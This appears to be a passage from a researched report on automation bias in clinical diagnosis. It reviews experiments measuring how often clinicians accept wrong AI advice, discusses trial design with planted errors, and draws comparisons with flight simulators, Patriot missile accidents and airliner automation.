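In the example, clinicians accepted 40 of the 100 wrong suggestions. If they would have made the same mistake unaided in 25 cases, all among those 40, they gave up a right answer in only 15 of a possible 75 cases. Relative self-reliance is then 80%, even though over-acceptance is 40%. All 40 errors leave the patient worse off than a correct diagnosis would, but the AI's suggestions caused only 15 of them.

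Researchers have not settled on one measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure whether people relied on AI appropriately. Ten used simple counts of wrong advice accepted and right advice rejected, and ten used the two relative rates. The other two used a scheme that labels each of the eight combinations of first decision, advice and final decision as beneficial or detrimental.

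Eight of the experiments also reported the agreement fraction, another name for the acceptance rate. Eight reported the switch fraction, the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. Raees and Papangelis point out that neither shows whether reliance was appropriate. The switch fraction excludes cases where the person already agreed with the AI, but switching to wrong advice raises it as much as switching to right advice.

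Guo and colleagues use a more demanding standard. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the same AI advice and the person's own first answer, and who knows how far to trust each. They divide the shortfall into the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the loss from following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. By this standard, accepting a wrong suggestion is not always a failure, because the ideal decision-maker would sometimes accept it too. That fits the narrow meaning of a commission error, which requires that better evidence was available. But applying the standard means working out what the ideal decision-maker would do with each scan, which few hospitals could do.

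Every measure that uses a first decision also has a practical problem. Collecting that decision requires people to answer before they see the AI's answer, and this commit-first workflow is itself something a hospital might want to test. If the hospital used relative self-reliance to evaluate an accept button, it would be evaluating the button and the commit-first workflow together. Schoeffer and colleagues add that people may anchor on their first answer, and that many real decisions don't include one. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review had people decide first, at least in part, so they may understate how often people accept wrong advice when the AI's answer is on the screen from the beginning.

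One way out is to get the unaided readings separately, either from other clinicians or from the same ones some weeks earlier.

First decisions still help show which kind of mistake is more common. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, four of them from skin cancer diagnosis and colonoscopy. People whose first decision disagreed with the AI's advice adopted that advice only 34% of the time when it was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. Out of every 100 cases, people disagreed with right advice in 21 and with wrong advice in 13. They resolved about 17 or 18 of these 34 disagreements correctly, but would have got 21 right by always accepting the AI's advice. For these people, a step that raised acceptance would probably have improved accuracy, even if it didn't help them spot errors.

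### An experiment with used cars

An experiment with car buyers shows how changing an interface can improve results much as step B does. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge whether the asking prices in 16 used-car listings were reasonable. The participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, but none were professional dealers or appraisers. An AI assessed each price, and the researchers chose the listings so that it was right in 75% of them.

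One group of 60 saw only the AI's overall verdict. A second group also saw two more verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the car's specifications. A third saw the overall verdict with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three verdicts, each with an explanation. The researchers hoped the extra detail would help people decide when to trust the AI.

| | Overall verdict only | All verdicts, with explanations |
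|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Accuracy improved by about five percentage points with the richest display, but people also accepted more of the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Over-acceptance rose from about 56% to 65%. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the groups differed almost exactly as they would if people had simply agreed with the AI more often. Even with the richest display, people scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

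The evidence is mixed on whether the richer display made people worse at catching errors. The differences between the four groups in how often people rejected wrong advice were small enough to be due to chance. But each group saw only about 240 wrong suggestions, and each would have needed about 530 for an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 43.8% to 35.4%. When the researchers combined groups, people who saw the separate verdicts rejected wrong advice 35.8% of the time, compared with 41.9% for people who didn't, a difference that was just statistically significant. Explanations made no detectable difference to how often people rejected wrong advice.

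Showing the separate verdicts cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25% in listings where the verdicts agreed with each other, and changed almost nothing where they conflicted. The agreement was not evidence that the advice was right, since all the verdicts came from the same model and the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed.

The experiment studied car buyers rather than clinicians, and it tested a richer display rather than a confirmation step. But its interface also made everyone spend at least 20 seconds on each listing before moving on, which resembles a step some hospitals might consider. People still accepted more than half of the wrong advice. Every group had the same delay, so we can't tell whether they would have accepted more without it.

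### Testing a step with planted errors

A hospital can't calculate over-acceptance from its software logs alone, because they don't record which suggestions were wrong. Doctors may not know either. Wolczynski and colleagues note that doctors often get no feedback on how their diagnoses turned out.

The hospital could avoid this problem by planting errors. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, list controlled studies with planted errors as a way to compare how often people rely on an AI with how often it is right. To test a confirmation step, the hospital would collect past cases in which a biopsy or later scans had settled the diagnosis. It would not use live cases, because a planted error could reach a patient. It would keep the AI's suggestion in most of the cases where it was right and replace it with a wrong one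 in the rest. The AI's real mistakes are better than invented ones, which might be too easy to spot. The hospital would then randomly assign clinicians to read the cases with or without the step, and record every acceptance, rejection and final diagnosis.

How many errors would it need? Suppose the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in over-acceptance from 40% to 30%, at the usual 5% significance level. The standard formula gives

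(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 − 0.3)² ≈ 353

wrong suggestions in each arm of the trial. If the hospital waited for errors to occur naturally, and the AI erred in 2% of cases, each arm would need 353 ÷ 0.02, or about 17,650 cases. Somebody would also have to establish the true diagnosis in enough of them to find the errors.

This is optimistic, because it treats every decision as independent. Some clinicians accept nearly everything and others are usually sceptical, so 20 decisions by one person contain less information than one decision each by 20 people. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of wrong suggestions per clinician and ρ measures how alike one clinician's decisions are. With 20 wrong suggestions each and a ρ of 0.05, which is only a guess, the multiplier is 1.95. The trial then needs about 690 wrong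 suggestions per arm, which would take more than 34,000 ordinary cases to produce. If errors were planted in one case out of ten, 35 clinicians per arm would be enough, each reading 200 cases.

A smaller trial might be enough if each clinician read some cases with the step and others without it, since the hospital could then compare clinicians with themselves. But habits picked up with the step might carry over to the cases without it.

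Planting errors can also change the behaviour the hospital wants to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people relied too much on a highly skilled AI and too little on a less skilled one. Clinicians who meet an error in every tenth case may become more suspicious than in ordinary work, where they meet one in every fifty. They may also check more carefully because they know someone will examine their answers. If both arms have the same errors and the same warning, the comparison is still fair, but over-acceptance in routine use could be higher than in either arm.

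The hospital should also test for omission errors by removing the AI's mark from some scans that contain a nodule. None of the three rates covers these errors, so the hospital would have to count separately how many of the unmarked nodules clinicians miss with and without the confirmation step.

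## How often do clinicians accept wrong AI advice?

Estimates vary widely between experiments. In one, pathologists dropped a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 7% of their judgements. In another, inexperienced radiologists rated fewer than 20% of mammograms correctly when the AI suggested the wrong category. Much of this gap comes from differences in what the researchers counted and what they compared it with. In most of the experiments, wrong advice made clinicians' decisions worse, and the effect was larger for less experienced clinicians. It is much less clear whether clinicians failed to check the advice, or checked it and found it convincing.

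### A trial with AI-trained physicians

In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside conventional references. Half of the physicians had access to the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six. Nobody had to look at the recommendations, but about 70% of participants did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

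Three physicians marked the answers without knowing who had received which advice. They gave credit for the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Physicians whose advice contained the planted errors averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the other participants. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

These scores appear to cover all six cases, and both groups had sound advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the planted errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases where they appeared. If the errors also had no effect on physicians who never consulted ChatGPT, they lowered the scores of those who did by about 40 points. These figures are rough, but they show how much an average over all cases can understate the effect of a wrong suggestion.

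The comparison group also had ChatGPT, but received correct advice, so the difference between the groups includes any benefit from that advice. We can't tell whether physicians did worse with wrong advice than they would have with none, which a hospital would want to know when deciding whether to buy the software.

### Wrong predictions and withheld ones

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured how clinicians performed without AI. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states and gave them the records of real patients with acute respiratory failure. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease can cause this condition alone or together, so the clinicians had to make three treatment decisions for every patient.

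Each clinician saw three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI model estimated how likely each disease was, and for three of the six patients the researchers flagged at least one of its predictions as potentially harmful. They knew the true diagnoses, so they could flag every wrong prediction. They also flagged some correct ones, about 11% of the total, to imitate an imperfect filter.

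About half of the clinicians saw all the predictions. The rest saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of each flagged prediction, an approach engineers call selective prediction. The table gives results only for the flagged predictions.

| | No AI | Flagged predictions shown | Flagged predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when the disease was absent | 40% | 55% | 41% |
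| Not treated when the disease was present | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 12 points. Withholding them returned unnecessary treatment to its original level, but clinicians missed as many necessary treatments as when they saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the lack of a prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, which would be very close to an omission error.

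After the three patients without AI, every clinician in the withheld group had to tick a box accepting that the model might or might not suspect the disease, and that "I should make an assessment on my own." This was a kind of confirmation step, but they completed it once, not for each patient, and it did not prevent the missed treatments. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used decision-support software in practice and by only 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference properly.

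The patients without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the fall in accuracy. The clinicians also expected to spend about 20 minutes in total on the nine patients, for a $50 gift card. They might check more carefully when treating a patient in person.

The same research group found a similar effect in a 2023 experiment with 457 clinicians. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that their accuracy was about 73% without AI. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 points, while a deliberately and systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The later experiment measured overtreatment and undertreatment separately, and found that hiding a bad prediction does not have the same effect as never having had an AI.

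### Explanations

The 2023 experiment also tested a popular remedy, which is to explain the model's predictions. Some of the clinicians saw an image with each prediction that marked the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. With these explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy by 9.1 percentage points instead of 11.3. The difference of about two points could easily be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a benefit of 7.2 points, which would undo most of the harm, to a further loss of 2.7.

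Such explanations may fail partly because an image can show that the model relied on the lower left lung without showing whether the shadow there is pneumonia, which is what the clinician wants to know. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it conveys.

Explanations have not added much in other work either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a literature review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction, and 88.5% with both a prediction and an explanation, but the increase from adding the explanation was not statistically significant. These overall figures don't show whether the surgeons got better at rejecting wrong predictions. Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, concludes that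 explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

This makes sense if clinicians mostly treat an explanation as another reason to agree. Those who already doubt the advice might use the explanation to find the flaw, but it may just reassure those who don't.

### Pathologists and the 7% figure

Planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a working AI that made its own mistakes. The 28 participants, nearly all of them qualified pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They did this alone and then again, after a two-week break, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

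The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true figure, because 25% is the minimum needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 judgements made with the AI, participants moved their estimate across this threshold to agree with it. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in the other 38.

The 7% is the 38 correct judgements that pathologists changed after wrong AI advice, divided by all 560 judgements. The 560 include cases where the AI was right or the pathologist was initially wrong, so the 7% is not the share of correct judgements that were overturned. Pathologists could only abandon a right answer for a wrong one from the AI when they were initially right and the AI was wrong. If there were 150 such cases, for example, they would have abandoned the right answer in 25% of them.

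The figure of 38 may also be too high, because estimates of tumour cells by eye are notoriously inconsistent. A pathologist who said 23% the first time might have said 27% two weeks later even without AI. If the AI's estimate was also wrongly above 25%, the change would count as automation bias. A second reading without the AI would have shown how often pathologists change their estimates anyway.

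The AI still helped overall. When participants had no time limit, their estimates were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the AI and 11.7 with it. Harmful reversals outnumbered helpful ones, but most improvements in an estimate don't move it across the 25% line.

Rosbach and colleagues showed half of the images with a ten-second countdown and measured how far each person moved towards the AI's estimate, on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. There were 19 harmful reversals with the countdown and 19 without it.

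The researchers argue that time pressure made these reversals more severe, because the resulting estimates were off by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. But each condition had only 19 reversals, and they varied widely, so the difference of about 8 points has a standard error of about 6 and could easily be due to chance.

### Novices and experts

In the best-known experiment on this subject, a 2023 mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues, suggestions presented as coming from an AI were wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. Even very experienced readers got only 45.5% right when the suggestion was wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, moderately experienced readers' accuracy fell from 81.3% with correct suggestions to 24.8% with incorrect ones, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

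Inexperienced readers may have accepted fewer than 80% of the wrong suggestions, because the BI-RADS scale has several categories and a reader could reject the suggestion and still choose the wrong one. The readers also never rated the same mammograms without a suggestion, so the figures do not show how many errors the suggestions caused. And they had just finished ten practice cases in which the suggestion was always right, which gave them a good reason to trust it.

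In *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch proposes making users feel accountable for their decisions, but the experiment did not test this.

Experts have done better in later studies. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, once with a commercial AI and once without. Half of the scans contained at least one false AI finding, typically a harmless loop or branch in a blood vessel. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely flagged spot in 63% of their ratings without the AI, but in only 23% with it. For the three most experienced readers, the figure was 63% both times.

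Moving from "certainly not present" to "likely not present" falls far short of diagnosing an aneurysm, but the novices also recommended a follow-up MRI for these false findings 21 times with the AI and 9 times without it. However, the AI raised the share of real aneurysms they found from 69% to 100%. A hospital that kept the AI from its junior doctors to protect them from automation bias would do more harm than good, at least on these scans.

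Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found an even sharper contrast. They gave 20 radiology residents written reports on 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. Each case had two versions, one with a sound estimate and one with a misleading estimate, and each resident saw only one version. Junior residents chose the right management in 77.3% of cases with sound estimates and 45.3% with misleading ones. For residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation, the rates barely differed, at 90.7% and 89.3%.

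Bad advice was easier for these residents to recognise than for the radiologists with 15 years of experience who accepted it. The residents were reading reports that described the findings in words, so anyone who knew what the words implied could see that the estimate didn't fit. The misleading estimates were also at least 33 percentage points away from the sound ones. The radiologists had to interpret the mammograms themselves, often choosing between neighbouring categories. Experience probably protects clinicians mainly when it lets them see that the AI is wrong, which depends on the case.

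### Why the figures differ

Apart from experience, these experiments differ in where the wrong advice came from and in what the researchers compared it with.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Planted in 3 of 6 cases | Right advice | Scores 14 points lower |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A real model's errors, for 3 of 6 patients | No AI | Accuracy down from 62% to 50% |
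| Rosbach and colleagues | A real model's errors, on about half of the images | The same person's earlier answer | Right answer abandoned in 7% of all judgements |
| Kim and colleagues | A real product's errors, on 10 of 20 scans | The same person without AI | Novices' "certainly not" ratings down from 63% to 23% |
| Atman and colleagues | Planted in one of two versions of each case | Right advice | Juniors' accuracy down from 77% to 45% |
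| Dratsch, as reported by RSNA | Planted in 12 of 40 cases | Right advice | Novices' accuracy down from about 80% to under 20% |

The rate at which clinicians accept wrong advice depends on how it is calculated. In the respiratory failure experiment, clinicians accepted about 50% of the wrong predictions. But they would have got 38% of those decisions wrong without AI, so the predictions added only about 12 percentage points of error. That is about 19% of the decisions they would have got right alone (12/62). The method that produced the pathologists' 7% would give an even smaller figure, because it also counts judgements where the AI was right.

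Wrong advice looks more harmful when compared with right advice than when compared with no advice. In the 2023 Michigan experiment, clinicians using the biased model scored 11.3 points lower than when working alone and 14.2 points lower than when using the ordinary model. The two comparisons differ more when right advice is very helpful, as it probably was for the junior residents.

Reviews can also make study results confusing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that correct AI support made an accurate decision ten times as probable in a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. That could only be true if they were right no more than 10% of the time without it, so the figure is presumably an odds ratio. If they had been right half the time alone, multiplying the odds by ten would make them right 91% of the time.

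A real model's errors also tend to fall on hard cases, where clinicians struggle too. If researchers compared clinicians' accuracy on those cases with their accuracy on cases the model got right, they would blame the AI for some mistakes caused by the difficulty of the case. Kim and colleagues avoided this by having the same people read the same scans with and without the AI. Studies that plant errors can avoid it by preparing two versions of each case, one with correct advice and one with wrong advice, as the breast-imaging experiment did.

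In each of these experiments, between 30% and about half of the cases contained bad advice, so participants may have been warier than they would be at work. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study from ordinary care of electrocardiograms that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. Because the study involved real patients and real computer errors, a quarter is arguably a better estimate for routine work than any figure in the table, though it covers only one diagnosis and one kind of software.

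### Clinicians who trust AI too little

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the studies that found it used crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who had no stake in the task and earned more by finishing quickly. Two gave experts unfamiliar work. Three gave experts a realistic task and found much weaker evidence of the bias. (These add up to ten studies rather than nine, so the survey contains a counting error.) All four studies that found no bias used experts on realistic tasks.

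Unrealistic tasks can't be the whole explanation for why people accept wrong AI advice, because the mammogram and aneurysm readers were radiologists doing a version of their normal work. People who don't care about a task won't check much, as the survey suggests. But it describes automation bias as always trusting the AI over one's own judgement, which few experts would do. The mammogram readers didn't, and wrong suggestions still made them much less accurate.

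The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They hired 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays, with or without an AI's predictions and with or without the patient's clinical history. They measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five senior chest radiologists. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve their average performance. Seeing the clinical history did improve it.

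Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists showed "automation neglect", meaning they gave the AI too little weight, and that they treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own even though both came largely from the same X-ray.

A radiologist can give an AI's advice too little weight and still end up too confident, if the advice is based on evidence the radiologist has already counted. Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that a disease is present, and a shadow on the X-ray raises them to 3 to 1. The AI also favours the disease by 3 to 1, based on the same shadow, so the odds should stay at 3 to 1 (75%). If the radiologist treats the AI's advice as independent evidence, the odds become 3 × 3, or 9 to 1 (90%). If the radiologist also gives the advice only half its proper weight, they become 3 × √3, or about 5.2 to 1 (84%).

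The finding that radiologists pay too little attention to AI on average is compatible with automation bias, because they can still accept its wrong advice in particular cases. In the experiment, the AI's predictions improved diagnoses when the AI was highly confident and made them worse when it was uncertain. The predictions also helped when the radiologists had been unsure and did harm when they had been confident.

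In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, people who initially disagreed with correct advice adopted it only about a third of the time. The pathologists also rarely changed their judgments, whether from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well alone.

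A confirmation step that makes clinicians more sceptical of AI advice in general could reduce how often they accept wrong advice but still do harm, by making them reject more of the good advice they already undervalue.

### Automation bias or ordinary misinformation?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu have a more basic objection to the trial with AI-trained physicians. They argue that it shows the effect of wrong information from any source, rather than automation bias in particular. A physician who reads a colleague's mistaken note will also tend to make a worse diagnosis.

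The objection seems right about this trial. In *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's public registry entry, Akhtar (2025) treats a larger gap in scores as a sign of stronger automation bias. But the same gap would appear if physicians had studied each recommendation carefully and found it persuasive, or if the errors had come from a textbook. The objection also applies to the other experiments in the table, since none of them presented the same wrong advice as coming from a person.

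Some indirect evidence suggests that advice from machines sways people more than advice from other people. Rosbach and colleagues note that people typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice, whereas the pathologists in their study moved about halfway towards the AI's. But the 30% figure comes from different people doing different tasks. Moving halfway is also roughly the right response to independent advice that is as good as one's own opinion, so it isn't a bias in itself.

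A better experiment would give two groups of clinicians the same advice, some of it wrong, and tell one group that it came from an AI and the other that it came from a colleague. A third group would get no advice. Most of the advice would have to be right, so that neither source seemed too unreliable to trust. If the wrong advice did equal harm in both groups, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu would be right that AI has no special effect.

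The researchers would need about 384 wrong suggestions per label to detect a difference between clinicians accepting 50% of the errors labelled as the AI's and 40% of those labelled as the colleague's, and more to account for differences between clinicians. The physicians given planted errors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues faced a total of 66 wrong recommendations.

The labels alone would not be enough, however, because a clinician could also rely on a trusted colleague's opinion instead of looking for evidence. The researchers would also have to observe whether clinicians looked. They could put the decisive evidence, such as a full-size image or a laboratory result, behind a click and record who opened it before deciding.

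This second measurement is more useful for designing a confirmation step. If clinicians who receive AI advice open the evidence less often than those who receive none, requiring them to open it might help. If they open it just as often and still side with the AI, they need better evidence or more skill in reading it, and asking them to confirm that they looked will change very little.

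## How does diagnosis differ from flying and military command?

Checking a machine's advice only helps if the person has reliable information to check it against. The students in the flight simulator had gauges that were always right. The soldiers who operated Patriot missile batteries in Iraq had little beyond the system's own radar picture. Clinicians usually have more time than either group, but the images and histories they rely on are ambiguous, and the AI may interpret them better than they do. When it does, a confirmation step that makes clinicians override the AI more often can lower accuracy.

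### The evidence and the cost of checking it

Skitka reports that all the students with the automated aid correctly recalled afterwards that their gauges and map were accurate. A confirmation step that reliably got them to look at the gauges and map would therefore have prevented nearly every commission error.

A radiologist who doubts a marked nodule usually has to go back to the same image the AI analysed. A biopsy is closer to the independent check that a gauge gives a pilot, but doctors can't take one for every suggestion. A confirmation step is therefore less useful in diagnosis than it could have been in the flight simulator, except when the AI's suggestion conflicts with a clear fact, such as a laboratory result or a past operation.

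People also seem to rely on machines most when checking is hardest. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants sorted shapes with an automated aid. When the shapes were hard to classify, participants were more likely to seek the aid's help, and its advice influenced them more. If clinicians behave the same way, they will rely on the AI most in the cases where a second look at the image helps them least.

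Checking took the students very little effort. They had to look away from the joystick task for a moment, but those with the aid steered no better than those without it, so they don't seem to have used the attention they saved to steer.

To check an AI's reading of a scan properly, a radiologist has to read the scan, which is most of the work the AI was supposed to reduce. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes radiologists who interpret hundreds of images a week, most of them without cancer. Requiring a one-second click won't make a busy radiologist do several minutes of extra work. Because checking takes so long, a confirmation step is less useful unless the software also makes the evidence quicker to find, for example by displaying last year's scan beside the suggestion.

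### Time and divided attention

Diagnosis usually allows more time for checking. A student had ten seconds to respond to a gauge, while a radiologist reading a routine scan can usually ask a colleague, look up the patient's history or recommend another scan in three months. A confirmation step should be more useful when people can act on their doubts, though this advantage shrinks in emergencies such as strokes.

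The effect of divided attention is harder to judge. Human-factors researchers have generally held that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, as the students did. If they are right, a radiologist reading one scan in a quiet room should be at fairly low risk, and a confirmation step would have little bias to correct.

Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, compared this view with the published evidence. They found 890 papers and included 40, of which six were about health care. Contrary to that view, people also showed automation bias when they had only one task. These single tasks typically involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and the machine's output was complicated to verify. Lyell and Coiera suggest that the bias depends on how much mental work a decision requires, whether from several tasks or one difficult one.

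A confirmation step that adds work, such as an extra screen or a compulsory text box, uses up some of the attention that the clinician needs for the scan. On this account, designers should try to make checking easier before they make it compulsory.

Lyell and Coiera's review included only studies in which people made errors with automation, so it can show that the bias occurs in single tasks but not how common it is. Few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition. Participants also had to be able to verify the machine's output and do the task by hand, so the review leaves out cases where a clinician has no good way to check.

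The explanation in terms of mental work is also less certain than the finding. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment on software that helps clinicians order drugs, in which researchers varied the task's complexity and whether they interrupted participants. Neither had a detectable effect on automation bias. Partly completed orders stayed on the screen, which may have helped participants resume after an interruption. The researchers acknowledge that more demanding interruptions in a real clinic might have had an effect.

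### Approval in a Patriot battery

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, a soldier must authorise each shot, so this mode has a confirmation step. In automatic mode, the system fires unless a soldier stops it.

A battery in Kuwait destroyed the British Tornado on 22 March 2003 as the aircraft returned from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The computer had classified the descending aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, longer than the ten seconds Cummings gives for vetoing a shot.

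The one independent check was an electronic query that equipment on friendly aircraft answers automatically, but the Tornado didn't answer. Its equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second type of query. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the soldiers lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

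Sources disagree about which mode the battery was in. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time, but the Ministry of Defence says the crew launched the missile. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) states that in some of the Patriot incidents, a soldier in semi-automatic mode confirmed a shot at a wrongly identified target. Even if this happened with the Tornado, the soldier who approved the shot had very little evidence that the computer's classification was wrong.

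The inquiry concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting would probably have saved the aircraft. But if the target had been a real missile, waiting could have killed the soldiers. A radiologist who asks for another scan seldom takes that kind of risk.

The Army then added a safeguard. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the system, writes in *Patriot Wars* that batteries stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before anything could fire. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were still in automatic mode, this amounted to an order to fire, and a Patriot missile destroyed the American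 F/A-18.

The officer had completed the safety step without understanding what it did. Diagnostic software could cause the same confusion. A radiologist might click to show that they have seen an AI finding, without realising that the click also adds it to the report.

Two batteries and a command centre had also wrongly agreed that the target was a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident, according to an account in the AI Incident Database based on a summary by US Central Command. But the reports were not independent, since both batteries used the same kind of system and the centre relied on what they sent. The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made a similar mistake when they treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own.

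After the second accident, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the shot. Hawley argues that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. No more missiles came, so the rule did no harm, but it could have led to deaths. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged that Patriot had successfully engaged at least eight of the nine enemy missiles that threatened the areas it was defending.

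The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. Hawley agrees that crews trusted the system too much, but doubts that control helps much without expertise. He argues that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. Most clinicians have spent years learning to diagnose patients without AI, so a confirmation step should be more useful to them than it was to Patriot crews.

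These accidents are a biased sample of approvals, because investigators look into the shots that operators wrongly allowed. When an operator stops a bad shot, there is no accident to investigate. The accidents show how approval can fail, but we can't use them to estimate how often it does.

### The final say in an airliner

Airbus and Boeing differ over what should happen when a pilot and the automation disagree. Kahn and colleagues explain that Airbus uses hard limits. Pilots can manoeuvre within a safe range, but the computer won't carry out a command that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which warn pilots but allow them to exceed them.

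Most confirmation steps in diagnosis resemble Boeing's approach, because the clinician can overrule any AI suggestion. An approach more like Airbus's would prevent a single clinician from dismissing certain AI findings, perhaps by requiring a second doctor to agree.

Hard limits make sense in an aircraft because engineers can work out and test what it can withstand. Doctors can set a maximum dose for a drug in much the same way, but nobody can set a comparable limit on which diagnoses a patient might have. This is a good reason to give clinicians the final say.

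But having the final say helps little if a person doesn't know what the machine is doing. Boeing added software called MCAS to the 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change to them well. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. US investigators found that when the software activated by mistake, the pilots did not respond as Boeing had assumed they would. A hospital makes a similar assumption if it counts on clinicians to catch an AI's errors without testing whether they do.

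Air France Flight 447, an Airbus that crashed in 2009, resembles diagnosis more closely than the student simulator does. Ice on parts of the aircraft caused inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot shut off. The crew then stalled the aircraft and failed to recognise the stall amid many warnings. Unlike the students, they couldn't assume their instruments were right, so they had to work out which ones to believe, much as a doctor does when a scan and a patient's symptoms point to different diseases.

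The accidents do not show that either approach is better. Kahn and colleagues note that both companies' aircraft are very safe, and that problems tend to arise when a manufacturer departs from its own approach or fails to explain a change.

### Errors and who pays for them

The simulator's aid was wrong in about 6% of its recommendations. The Patriot missile system shot down only two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 missions during the war. But there were so few enemy missiles that these two mistakes made up 18% of its engagements, a rate the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

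Cancer screening has the same problem, because nearly everyone screened is healthy. *Screening mammography performance according to breast density* compares radiologists with an AI working alone. The AI flagged 7.1% of mammograms, and only 1.5% of the flagged ones showed cancer. Judging by its other results, it missed a cancer in about one in 1,700 of the mammograms it did not flag.

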